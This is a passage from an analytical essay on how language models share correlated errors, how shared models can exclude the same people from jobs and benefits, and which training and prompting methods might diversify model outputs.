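More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Coming from the same company raised agreement by only 2 points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face, after allowing for the other factors studied. A Google model and one from the software company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. An agency could therefore buy models from two suppliers that are practically the same.

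Models may agree on wrong answers partly because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and an accurate model's few remaining errors are likely to be the plausible ones. Whatever the cause, if a second chatbot repeats the first one's mistake, the mistake looks like a confirmed fact to the person asking.

Newer models show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a benchmark from October 2026, the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

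*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested how well models judge which of two answers is better. The errors of leading judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between judges from Google's Gemini family. The leading models were more accurate than the open ones tested, but their errors overlapped more. The experiment does not identify the cause.

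Spiro (2026) found a still higher figure in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, which asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast the outcomes of 568 yes-or-no questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. This overstates how much the models have in common, because Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any knowledge or bias.

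### Simulated employers

Kim and colleagues also simulated how correlated models would affect job applicants. They had 20 models rate 60 real CVs against 30 job descriptions, then assumed that each employer would interview its top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 employers chose at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). If the employers used a variety of language models, about 20% would get none. If they all used the same model, 75% would get none, because every employer would pick the same quarter.

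Using different models therefore removed most of the exclusion that a single model would cause, but left far more than random choice would. Random choice is a harsh comparison, because good employers should partly agree about who can do a job, and some of the CVs were poor matches. The simulation also counts interviews instead of jobs. When Kim and colleagues gave each employer one vacancy and let applicants choose between offers, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better if all employers used the same model. Those who received offers had more of them to choose from. This result depends on competition for a limited number of jobs, whereas awarding a benefit to one carer usually doesn't reduce what another receives.

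### Exclusion before and after post-training

The most direct evidence on whether post-training makes models reject the same people comes from *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, September 2026). It compares the base and post-trained versions of ten open models from different developers, including Olmo 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, each with between 14 and 35 billion parameters.

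In each prompt, the researchers described a vacancy and two applicants and asked the model whom to interview. They generated the applicants from data on real careers in 76 occupations. They then changed one applicant's name and graduation date to suggest a Black or white person, a man or a woman, and someone under 35 or over 45. This gave eight versions of each applicant, all with the same qualifications. Each model judged every version 20 times, with the applicants' order reversed in half of the trials.

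Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time. The table shows how the exclusion rates changed.

| Measure | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants excluded overall | 5.6% | 17.3% |
| Least excluded of the eight groups | 2.9% | 12.2% |
| Most excluded of the eight groups | 8.3% | 21.7% |

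If each model had been equally likely to favour either applicant, independently of the others, nine or more of the ten would have rejected a given applicant about 1% of the time. If all ten had always agreed, the figure would have been about 50%, because one of the two applicants in each comparison is rejected. The base models were therefore already above chance, and the post-trained models were still well below complete agreement.

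Most of the rise seems to come from models agreeing more about qualifications. The researchers measured how well each applicant's job title, degree and skills matched the vacancy. These measures explained 9.3% of the variation in the base models' choices and 16.5% in the post-trained models'. After setting aside the changes in name and age, the average correlation between two models' choices rose by 0.377, while the correlation between their demographic biases rose by only 0.092.

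Some of the new agreement may still be unfair. The larger correlation reflects everything about the two applicants that the researchers did not deliberately vary, including their universities, so it would also rise if all the models had learned to favour famous universities. Even after post-training, the measured qualifications explained only a sixth of the variation.

Bias still affected which groups were excluded most. Post-training made the models 3.6 percentage points less likely to choose older applicants, and eight of the ten shifted in this direction. Older applicants had an average exclusion rate of 20.1%, compared with 14.5% for younger ones. The models' race and gender biases changed less consistently.

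Preference tuning was probably not the main cause of the age bias, at least in Olmo. The disadvantage for older applicants was 5.1 points in the base model, rose to 10.1 after supervised fine-tuning and fell to 9.4 after preference tuning. Supervised fine-tuning was also the stage that most improved how well the model took account of qualifications.

Exclusion rates depend heavily on the method. When Bone and colleagues asked the models to rate one applicant at a time from 1 to 10, group exclusion rates ranged from 0.4 to 0.9% for the base models and from 47 to 55% for the post-trained ones. The effect was in the same direction as in the main experiment, but its size was very different. The main experiment also has ten models judge the same applicant against the same rival for the same job, rather than following anyone through applications to ten employers, and it uses short profiles instead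 of full CVs.

The study also leaves out a way tuning could increase exclusion without changing which applicant a model usually chooses. Suppose ten employers each run their own model once, and each model has a 40% chance of accepting a particular applicant. The chance that all ten reject the applicant is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. If tuning raises each model's chance of rejection from 60% to 98.3%, as the formula for preference tuning predicts at β = 0.1, the chance that all ten reject the applicant rises to 84%. Bone and colleagues' measure would hardly register this change, because it counts a 40% chance of acceptance and a 1.7% chance alike as less than half. But the applicant would lose the occasional acceptance that random variation provided before tuning.

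### Real applications through one supplier

Real decisions about the same person are much harder to obtain. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, got them from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for 156 employers. Applicants played online games, and a machine-learning model used the results to decide whether to recommend them. Pymetrics had 555 models for 1,746 positions, so many positions shared a model. The data covers about 3.4 million applicants and 4.2 million applications between December 2018 and December 2022. It links applications that the same person made to different employers, although the models were not language models.

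Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If every position had independently rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, the figure would have been about 3%. Among those who applied to ten, 4% received none, whereas the same calculation gives about 0.02%. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% is about 20 people. The figure for four positions is based on more than 35,000 people. The researchers' own baseline allowed for differences in rejection rates between positions, and the observed share of people with no recommendation was above it for every number of applications.

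The overlap came from inputs as well as models. Pymetrics reused a person's game results for any application in the next 330 days, so one poor performance could affect every application in that period. Yet in a simulation of 939 applicants and 495 models, no applicant would have been rejected by every model, and even the least successful would have been recommended by 52. To bring the share of people with no recommendation below 0.1%, applicants would have needed about 25 applications each, compared with 10 if decisions had been independent.

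For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study that had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The number of applicants rejected by every company was close to what would be expected if the companies had decided independently. This suggests that a single supplier increases the overlap, but the comparison is weak because the earlier researchers designed their invented applicants to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ways that many employers would notice. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that relying on one algorithm raises the risk of systemic exclusion at all. To settle the point, a study would need to put the same applicants through both related and unrelated systems. The pymetrics data also contains no independent measure of who would have done the job well, so the number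 of mistaken rejections is unknown.

### How to measure it across public agencies

Public bodies share suppliers. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2023 report that eight of the ten largest US federal agencies used hiring algorithms from one company, HireVue. But a list of suppliers cannot show whether the same people get wrong results from several agencies. Researchers need to link each person's outcomes across agencies and know what each outcome should have been.

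A study could start with invented residents, because this needs no private records. Advisers would write full descriptions of perhaps 2,000 people, including many whose circumstances trigger exceptions, and work out the right result for each person at each agency. Testers would then submit each case to every agency's system in the form that agency normally receives it. They would record a failure only when the result was wrong, so correctly refusing an ineligible person would not count.

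Suppose agencies A and B share a model, agency C uses a different one, and each gets 100 of the 2,000 cases wrong. Any two agencies would have five failures in common by chance.

| Pair of agencies | Failures in common | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, same model | 40 | 8 |
| A and C, different models | 24 | 4.8 |

The overlap between A and C shows that much of the problem would remain with different models, perhaps because some cases are hard or the official guidance is unclear. The shared model might explain the 16 extra joint failures for A and B. If 14 cases appear in both rows, the 95% margin of error on that difference is about ±12, so a much smaller study could easily miss it.

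To check whether the model causes the shared failures, testers could run C's system with A's model while keeping C's documents and instructions. If C then had about 40 failures in common with A, the model would be the likely cause. If the number stayed near 24, they should look for something else that A and B share, such as a database or a set of instructions. They should also run each case several times, since answers can vary from run to run.

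When a test covers ten agencies, the distribution of failures per person, as in the ten-agency table, is more useful than a count of the people whom all ten fail. That count will often be zero even when failures overlap a good deal. The distribution also shows how many people suffer three or four failures.

Invented cases can't show how often the problem occurs in real life or whether staff correct it. To find out, an independent body would have to link real records from several agencies, replacing names with codes. Reviewers would judge a sample of each agency's outcomes without seeing what the other agencies had decided. Bommasani and colleagues (2022) warn that privacy rules may make such links difficult or impossible. In the hiring study, the supplier already held linked records and gave researchers a version without names. A supplier to several agencies might be able to do the same,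 if the law and its contracts allow it.

Real records would probably understate the overlap. If one agency wrongly tells a carer that they do not qualify, the carer may never apply to the next, so the second failure never appears in the data. Researchers could reduce this gap by interviewing people who got a wrong result from one agency about where else they sought help.

Results also need to be reported separately for each agency. At pymetrics, Black applicants' overall recommendation rate was 90% of white applicants', above the 80% threshold that American regulators use as a warning sign. When the researchers examined positions one at a time, about one in ten had a ratio below 80% and a statistically significant gap.

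If researchers cannot link individuals across agencies, they can still compare failure rates for the same group at different agencies, but they will miss some of the overlap. In the 2022 experiments with census data, failures were clearly concentrated on particular individuals, but a comparison by race showed almost no concentration. Carers who cannot trace a child's father would be just as hard to find in a comparison by race, age or sex.

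## Deciding whether agencies should share one model

Sharing a model does not change how many people miss out when agencies have a fixed number of places to fill, but it can when everyone who qualifies should receive something, as with many benefits. The main published defence of shared models deals mostly with hiring, where places are fixed, so it supports sharing better for public services with fixed places than for those that everyone who qualifies should receive.

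### Which models governments use

The United States government negotiates AI prices centrally but buys from several companies. Its purchasing agency, the General Services Administration (GSA), arranges discounts under a programme called OneGov. The table shows three of the offers GSA lists.

| Product | Price | Who can buy it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Enterprise (Anthropic) | 40% off tokens until January 2029 | Federal, state, local, territorial and tribal bodies |
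| ChatGPT Enterprise (OpenAI) | 50% off tokens until December 2028 | Federal, state, local, territorial and tribal bodies |
| Gemini for Government (Google) | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 | Federal agencies |

GSA (2025) also announced access to xAI's Grok models for $0.42 per organisation. Nextgov's *OneGov deals helping expand agencies’ AI adoption, GSA official says* (2026) mentions a similar deal for Meta's open models. In that article, the official describes the agreements as options for agencies to consider. Agencies can also use several at once. The government's personnel office, for example, has four AI tools, according to *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement* (Jamison, 2026).

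Agencies may have access to fewer different models than the number of contracts suggests. According to another GSA announcement (2025), Perplexity's product for government runs models from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as its own, so an agency that bought it for a second opinion might get the model it already had. The deals also mostly cover general tools for staff. GSA says about 3.5 million federal employees have wider access, but that figure does not show which model, if any, helps to decide a claim.

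The public uses a more concentrated system. America.gov, a chatbot that the White House launched on 29 September 2026, draws its answers from about 29,000 government websites. *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) reports that GSA runs the chatbot and that Gemini and Grok power it. A visitor does not necessarily get a second opinion just because the site uses two models.

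For now, America.gov only provides information, including on eligibility and deadlines. Oberoi (2026), in *The US government now has an AI chatbot*, reports that applications and renewals should follow from 2027. The order that set up the site covers online services with more than 100,000 users a year, except tax filing, defence and intelligence. Robles (2026), in *Ex-government tech leaders pitch new vision for America.gov*, reports that some former government technology leaders want to go further and change the underlying systems that determine eligibility for federal and state benefits. If those systems shared a fault, people would get wrong decisions about their benefits as well as wrong advice.

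In Britain, GOV.UK Chat uses official pages to answer questions in the government's app. Big Issue's *Government launches new AI chatbot* describes the launch but does not name the model. Advisers would need to know which model it uses to judge whether another chatbot gives an independent answer.

### How a better ranking can produce worse choices

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that two agencies recruiting from the same applicants can both end up with worse staff after adopting a more accurate ranking, even when each agency acts sensibly.

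Suppose two agencies each want to hire one of the same three applicants. The best would do work worth 10, the middle one 2 and the weakest nothing. Each agency's own ranking is correct 70% of the time and exactly reversed the other 30%, and the two agencies make their mistakes independently. They hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked person still available. A company then offers both agencies the same ranking, which is correct 80% of the time.

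| Who gets hired | Total value | Separate rankings | Shared ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best and middle | 12 | 49% | 80% |
| Best and weakest | 10 | 42% | 0% |
| Middle and weakest | 2 | 9% | 20% |
| Average total value | | 10.26 | 10.00 |

With separate rankings, both agencies overlook the best applicant only if both make a mistake, which happens 9% of the time. A single mistake in the shared ranking makes both agencies overlook that applicant, which happens 20% of the time.

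Each agency gains by adopting the shared ranking, whatever the other does. If the other keeps its own ranking, adopting the shared one raises an agency's average from 5.13 to 5.82. If the other has already adopted it, doing the same raises the average from 4.82 to 5.00. Both therefore adopt it, and their averages fall from 5.13 to 5.00.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem needs two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice in either ranking must still be better on average than the second choice in that ranking. Second, an agency that hires second must do better when the agency before it used a less accurate ranking. If both hold, then for any level of accuracy in the private rankings, there is a more accurate shared ranking that makes everyone worse off. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee filling two posts. After hiring its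 first choice, the committee would do better to rank the remaining applicants again the next day than to hire the runner-up from its original list.

In the example, the effect occurs only if the shared ranking is correct between about 78% and 83% of the time. Above that range, sharing improves the total, and below it the agencies would not both choose to share. A central office that required them to share could cause a loss at any accuracy below 83%. The effect also depends on how much each applicant's work is worth. If the middle applicant's work were worth 6 instead of 2, sharing would raise the average total from 12.58 to 14.

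Hedden and Raghavan (Manish Raghavan worked on both papers) describe the loss in this model as modest. They cite a later result that when firms can choose between shared and independent rankings, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one the firms reach.

The theorem also assumes that once one agency selects an applicant, the others cannot select the same person. It is therefore relevant to recruiting staff or awarding competitive grants, but has little relevance to deciding who qualifies for an allowance, because two agencies can both pay the same person a benefit.

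### The unfairness of being refused everywhere

Kyle Behm was turned down for job after job, then learned that all the employers used the same hiring algorithm. It seems to have marked him down because of a mental health condition. Hedden and Raghavan retell the story from a 2016 book by Cathy O'Neil. Each employer saw one ordinary rejection, so none was well placed to notice the pattern.

According to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that systemic exclusion of this kind is unfair to the people it affects even if overall accuracy is high. They argued that the people excluded need not belong to a recognised social group, so their argument can cover carers who cannot trace a child's father, even though discrimination law does not treat these carers as a group.

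In a later manuscript, Creel argues that people could reasonably reject a shared system if a workable, low-cost alternative would exclude fewer people, not just different ones. Creel would prefer that each employer add some randomness to its own screening, so that more applications reach a human recruiter.

Hedden and Raghavan doubt that reaching a recruiter helps someone much if they still don't get the job. That is a fair reply for hiring, where a recruiter who reads one more application still has only one job to give. Human attention is worth more in a benefits office, because a caseworker who reads one more claim can grant it.

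Jain and colleagues object to shared models on different grounds, using Joseph Fishkin's idea of a bottleneck, a narrow point through which people must pass to reach opportunities. A bottleneck is more severe when it affects more people and opportunities, and when it is an absolute bar rather than a mild preference. They illustrate this with an imagined society where a contest at sixteen decides who becomes a warrior, and warriors get everything of value. Even if every child had the same training, there would be only one way to succeed. A severe bottleneck can therefore be objectionable even when the test is fair, so making a shared model more accurate would not fully answer the objection.

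By this standard, America.gov already affects a great many people but does not strictly control access, because it only gives information. It would become a severe bottleneck if people had to apply through it and a model decided whose application could proceed. People with complex cases can still ring a helpline instead of using GOV.UK Chat.

Fishkin proposes dealing with bottlenecks by creating several paths to success, with different ways of judging people. This suits careers better than benefits such as Guardian's Allowance, for which the law sets one test. Officials should not apply different versions of that test to give people more chances, but they can provide more than one way of checking whether someone meets it.

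### Where the number of places is fixed

If 100 people apply for 90 places on training courses, ten will miss out however many models the courses use. Hedden and Raghavan use this point, which they credit to a 2024 paper by Peng and Garg, to dispute the claim that sharing a model leaves more people with nothing. Even when courses share a ranking, someone rejected by one can be accepted by another. If each course has one place, the person ranked second misses out on the first course but gets into the next, because the person ranked first has already taken a place. More people may miss out, however, if courses waste time pursuing the same few applicants and fail to fill some places.

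Sharing a model changes who misses out, but it doesn't always disadvantage a particular group. If every available model ranks some group last, a shared model is certain to exclude such a group, while a mixture of models might not. A shared model cannot exclude a whole group if no model is that biased, but a mixture still could. For example, if each course has one place and a different person ranked first, someone who ranks second on every list gets nothing.

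Hedden and Raghavan think that bias may be easier to find and correct in a single system. An inspector can trace each result to a position on one ranking, whereas with several rankings the result also depends on who chose first. The operator of a single system can also repair or break it for everyone at once. America.gov began refusing political questions while President Trump was still speaking at its launch, and its operators could correct or introduce a wrong benefit rule as quickly.

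Peng and Garg's model shows advantages to both shared and separate rankings. With many independent rankings of equal accuracy, each applicant has many chances to be noticed, and as the number of rankings grows without bound, only the best applicants get places. This result assumes that very large errors are rare. If they are common enough, separate rankings choose almost at random, because an applicant's highest score mostly reflects luck. A shared ranking also gives every successful applicant their first choice. With separate rankings, applying more widely helps a person get a better match, which favours people with the time and money to do so.

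When schools break ties in admissions by lottery, they can share one random order of pupils or each draw their own. According to research cited by Hedden and Raghavan, one shared order places more pupils at one of their top choices. Sharing can be better here because a random order involves no judgment that could be wrong. A model that ranks families by need can make errors, and an error about one family would be repeated at every school or housing provider that used the model.

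Agencies could combine several models into one, called an ensemble, and all use its ranking. Hedden and Raghavan simulated firms choosing among 1,000 candidates of varying quality. The firms made the best hires when they all used the average of their separate estimates. They did almost as well when each used its own estimate, and somewhat worse when they all shared one ordinary estimate. The average did best because each decision used every firm's information instead of just one firm's.

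The simulation assumed that the separate estimates had independent errors, but real models' errors are not independent. An ensemble also costs more, because someone has to build and maintain each part, and it can perform worse than expected, as the majority vote did on the Colombian law test.

Hedden and Raghavan think the strongest objection to sharing a model is that it can stop a system from learning. Suppose an employment service never offers a course to people with long gaps in their work history, because its model predicts that they will drop out. The service will then never find out whether they would have finished. If different services use different models, some of those people may get a place, and their results can correct the mistake. In the researchers' simulations of repeated hiring, firms with separate starting information made better choices over time than firms sharing one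 equally good source. Firms that pooled all their separate information at the start did better still.

When places are rationed, one shared ranking is defensible if an independent body can inspect it and check who keeps missing out. Agencies can further reduce the risk that the same people miss out repeatedly by pooling information from several models and giving some places to people whose prospects are uncertain. Where applicants have equal claims, a lottery is fairer than choosing between them by small differences in a model's score. Hedden and Raghavan resist lotteries in hiring because candidates differ in merit, but two families in the same housing need may have equally strong claims.

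### Where everyone who qualifies should receive the benefit

Hedden and Raghavan accept that using different models would get more people hired if every employer hired anyone who scored above a fixed threshold. They set this case aside because it would require employers to create more jobs. But many benefits do work this way, because the law entitles everyone who meets its conditions to the money. There is therefore no fixed number of places to limit the harm of a shared mistake.

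They give film awards as an example of the same structure. Every awards committee could choose the same actor, so a shared ranking would leave more actors without a prize. They expect competition to reduce this, because audiences would lose interest if all the ceremonies had the same winners. Firms can also profit by hiring good people whom others have overlooked. A benefits office has no such incentive, because its spending goes up when it finds an overlooked claimant.

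If agencies used different models, they would also accept more people who do not qualify. Suppose 1,000 eligible and 1,000 ineligible people claim a benefit, and a model refuses 10% of the eligible people and accepts 5% of the ineligible. The table compares several ways to decide, assuming that two different models make independent errors and that everyone the first model refuses gets a second decision. The last two rows also assume that the two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width and that the threshold is set so that only ten eligible people are refused.

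| How the agency decides | Eligible people refused | Ineligible people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 100 | 50 |
| Same model again after a refusal | 100 | 50 |
| Different model after a refusal | 10 | 98 |
| One model with a lower threshold | 10 | 274 |
| Average of two models' scores | 10 | 35 |

A second model prevents 90 wrongful refusals but adds 48 wrongful payments. The choice depends on how much harm each mistake does. A wrongful refusal can leave a family without money for food, while the agency may be able to recover an overpayment, though recovery can itself cause hardship. The numbers also depend on who applies. With 3,000 ineligible claimants instead of 1,000, the second model would add about 143 wrongful payments.

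An agency could refuse fewer eligible people by making one model more lenient. In this example, that leads to far more wrongful payments than adding a second model, so the second model adds information the first lacks. Averaging the two models' scores works best, as Hedden and Raghavan's argument for ensembles would suggest. Much of this gain disappears if the models make similar mistakes. With a correlation of 0.4 between their errors, averaging would accept about 121 ineligible people instead of 35.

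Claimants usually cannot take a claim to another office to have a different model decide it. Using different but equally accurate models for different benefits would spread wrongful refusals over more people without reducing their number. This would still help, because a household can often survive losing one payment but not all of them.

Where many councils run the same scheme, using different models could also mean that two people in the same circumstances get different decisions because they live on opposite sides of a council boundary. This conflicts with the principle of equal treatment in the Council of Europe's code.

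For an entitlement, independent checks on each claim are therefore more useful than a different model in each agency. Agencies can share a model for the first decision if someone who does not rely on it reviews refusals. A caseworker who sees the model's answer first may follow it, so the review is more independent if the caseworker reads the claim before seeing the answer. The review also has to cover people who do not ask for one. If 30 of the 100 people wrongly refused asked for a second decision, and it corrected 27 of those cases, 73 people would still go without the entitlement.

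### Where people only want information

One person getting a correct answer doesn't prevent anyone else from getting one. People can also ask more than one service for advice, but they usually cannot take a claim to more than one office. Variety is therefore more useful among sources of advice than among the offices that decide claims, provided the sources really differ.

An agency's AI tool and the one a person uses to check its answers may differ less than people think. Josephine McCartney of The Childhood Trust, a charity, told Big Issue that someone who didn't know how to get child benefit or housing support would probably just use Google's AI. In the United States, a person who used it to check an answer from America.gov might be getting both answers from Gemini.

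Conflicting answers are also a problem. A carer who gets advice to claim from one chatbot and not to claim from another has to decide which to believe, and may simply give up. Public bodies can limit this by having all their chatbots use and link to the same official pages for the rules, while varying the models or people that apply those rules to a case. But if a shared page is out of date or omits an exception, changing the model will not help.

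An information service that wrongly tells someone they are ineligible can do as much harm as a refused claim, and it leaves the person with no decision to appeal. A Big Issue article cites an estimate by Policy in Practice that about £24 billion of benefits and other financial support goes unclaimed in Britain each year, partly because people do not realise they might be eligible. In the same article, Javier Ruiz Diaz of Amnesty International UK says he would be concerned if the chatbot gave information that could dissuade people from asking for social security.

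Sharing one model for general information, such as opening hours or how to find a form, is low risk and makes corrections simpler. Advice on whether someone qualifies needs a source that does not depend on that model, and it must be accessible to the people most likely to need it. GOV.UK Chat works only in English and on fairly recent phones. Lizzie Cho, who runs the London charity Nova New Opportunities, expects the chatbot to help many people but fears it might exclude those in the greatest need. For them, a local adviser who knows the exceptions would add more variety to the advice available than a second chatbot.

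## Choosing a remedy that fits the failure

More varied answers can help an official who wants to know what residents think, but they do not help a carer who needs to know whether to claim an allowance. The carer's question has one right answer, and in the earlier 90/10 example, more people lost the right answer through sampling than gained it. In *Beyond One Output* (2026), practitioners who write prompts likewise wanted consistency for tasks such as stating facts and variety for tasks such as creative writing.

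### Training a model to give more than one answer

The remedy that Xiao and colleagues propose for preference collapse, called preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for spreading probability across answers. The new objective is

average of r(y) − average of ln π(y)

The second term, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the output, which is highest when every answer is equally likely. The reference model no longer appears, so the best trade-off is

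π*(y) ∝ exp(r(y))

If 60% of raters prefer A to B, the tuned model gives A 60% of the time, even if it gave A 99% of the time before tuning.

Taken literally, the formula gives some probability to every possible string of tokens, and nonsense strings far outnumber sensible ones. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply it only to text that the reference model finds reasonably probable. This keeps the output readable, but it could exclude a sound answer that the reference model rarely gives.

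They measured how far each tuned model's preferences between pairs of responses were from the reward model's, with zero as a perfect match. Preference matching reduced the distance from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The Llama figures, a 29% improvement, come from the setting where ordinary tuning did worst. At β = 0.1, the best result was 1.33, compared with 1.53 for ordinary tuning, an improvement of 13%. In the comparison with the 29% improvement, entropy also fell from 1.05 to 0.79, and answers more than doubled in length. The method therefore brought the model closer to the raters' split without making its output more varied.

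GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards instead. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), first picks out the answers that score above a chosen threshold. Among these, it takes the one that the reference model finds most probable as an anchor, z. It then gives every good answer y the reward

r(z) + β · ln[π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)]

so rarer answers get a larger bonus. In the formula for the optimum, this bonus exactly cancels the reference model's preference, and all good answers become equally likely. Suppose a model names the council 45% of the time when someone asks who can help with a claim, and a charity 5% of the time, and both are right. Ordinary tuning would ideally lead to a 90/10 split between them. At β = 0.1, MARA adds about 0.22 to the charity's reward, and the ideal split becomes 50/50.

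When GX-Chen and colleagues repeated their experiment with the numbers 1 and 2, many MARA runs learned to produce both about equally often. The results were less clear for a small chat model answering creative questions. Two versions of MARA produced an average of 4.1 and 4.6 distinct kinds of answer, compared with 3.9 and 4.0 for two ordinary methods, each with a standard error of about 0.25. A measure based on embeddings showed no improvement.

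MARA would be risky for advice on entitlements. If the reward model scores a plausible but wrong answer above the threshold, MARA makes that answer as likely as the right one. MARA is better suited to tasks where someone can check that every answer above the threshold is acceptable, such as suggesting sources of help from an approved list.

### Fine-tuning to the variety found among people

Some models already give answers that are too varied. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared models with people by how often two independent answers to the same question match. If people split 60/40 on a survey question, two of them give the same answer 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A model that splits 95/5 gives the same answer twice 90.5% of the time. Dividing the model's rate by the human rate gives 1.74. A ratio above 1 means the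 model is too uniform, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied.

Researchers tested four small chat models from the Gemma and Qwen families on three large opinion surveys, asking each model to answer as a member of a described demographic group. Three of the models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. They then fine-tuned all four models on real people's answers, without adding a term to encourage variety. After about 3,000 examples, the median ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey.

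Fine-tuning on smaller datasets sometimes made results worse. One Qwen model started close to the human level, but early fine-tuning raised its ratio on an American survey to 2.22 before it recovered. Sampling noise helps explain this. Suppose the true split is 60/40, but small samples lead one model to learn 80/20 and another 40/60. The two splits average to the true one, but two answers from the same model match 68% of the time for the first model and 52% for the second. The average match rate is therefore 60%, when the correct rate is 52%.

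On programming problems, both Qwen models produced more varied solutions than human programmers did, while both Gemma models produced less varied ones. Fine-tuning on human solutions brought all four closer to the human level. An agency that added a diversity bonus without first measuring how varied the model's solutions already are could therefore make the model less like the people it was meant to resemble.

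Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two matching rates is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. A model that closely reproduces people's answers must therefore have about the right variety. But a model can have the right variety and still get the answers wrong. If it splits 40/60 where people split 60/40, it has a perfect ratio of 1 but reports the minority view as the majority's. The study measured only groups with at least 60 respondents to a question, so it can't show whether fine-tuning helps a model represent very small groups. To fine-tune a model, a council would need thousands of answers from its own residents, and for many questions it could report those answers directly.

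### Asking for several answers in one prompt

Verbalized sampling needs no training. The prompt from Zhang and colleagues tells the model to write five responses, each with a probability. The user can ask for responses from the whole range or only unlikely ones, such as those with a probability below 0.10. The idea is that a tuned model asked for a joke gives its most typical one, but when asked for a set of jokes with probabilities, it gives a typical set, which contains several different jokes.

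In creative writing, the method increased diversity by 1.6 to 2.1 times compared with asking for one response. In a test on poems with a tuned Tülu model, it kept 67% of the base model's diversity, while ordinary prompting kept 24%. More capable models benefited more, and weaker ones sometimes wrote worse responses. Each request takes longer and costs more because the model writes several answers.

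Asking for a simple list may achieve much of the same effect as verbalized sampling. When people rated how much pairs of jokes differed on a scale from 1 to 4, ordinary prompting scored 1.83, asking for five jokes scored 2.93, and verbalized sampling scored 3.01. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original verbalized sampling prompt with a plain request for all the answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request had a coverage score of 93% and verbalized sampling had 78%. With a small Llama model, the scores were 92% and 89%.

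A model can also estimate public opinion more accurately by describing the distribution of answers than by answering as individual people. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A on all 200 attempts. When they asked for the distribution in a single reply, it gave the right one. They then compared two ways of estimating Americans' answers to 100 survey questions. When GPT-4o answered as 100 invented people, 46% of the answers would have had to change to match the real results. When it estimated the distribution directly, the share was 22%.

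Raising the temperature would not have solved the problem, because for some tasks the model favoured one answer so strongly that a 70/30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, and the highest available setting was 2. Changing the wording and the order of the options between calls reduced the survey error by 21%, which is useful when a study needs a separate answer for each invented person.

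An official preparing a consultation could use these prompts to list views worth asking about. The prompts can't replace the consultation, because an error of 0.22 is much larger than the 3% share of residents who raised the wheelchair problem in the earlier example.

The probabilities could also mislead someone seeking advice. A reply of "not eligible, 90%; eligible, 10%" may be accurate across everyone who asks, but the carer needs to know which group they are in. The reply helps only if it explains when each answer applies, and then the percentages are unnecessary.

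### When groups of raters disagree

If pooled votes hide a minority's preferences, making the output more varied is an indirect remedy. Chakraborty and colleagues instead train a separate reward model for each group. Their method starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices, retrains the models on their assigned raters, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. It then tunes a single language model, improving it at each step for whichever group has the lowest average reward. They call this MaxMin because it maximises the minimum group reward.

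The table shows how often each tuned model's answers beat the original model's, as a range across three datasets with simulated raters.

| Training | By the majority's preferences | By the minority's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, ten-to-one majority | 54.0–56.0% | 45.0–46.0% |
| One reward model, equal groups | 53.7–56.0% | 52.0–54.0% |
| MaxMin | 54.5–57.8% | 55.6–60.0% |

MaxMin raised the minority's results without lowering the majority's. But its reward models appear to have been trained on data from equal numbers of raters in each group, so the middle row is the fairer comparison. Compared with that row, the minority's results improved by 2 to 8 points, and with only 50 prompts, the smaller gains could be due to chance.

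The majority would lose more if the groups wanted opposite things. In the earlier population, four-fifths of people usually chose A and one-fifth usually chose B. Weighting the two groups' rewards equally would produce about half A and half B, so the majority would get its usual choice half the time instead of almost always. That may be reasonable for the tone of a letter, but not for a question of law.

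Even deciding which group is worst off involves a judgment. The formula that turns votes into rewards determines only the differences between answers' rewards. Adding 1 to all of one group's rewards would leave its predicted choices unchanged, but could stop the group from counting as the worst off.

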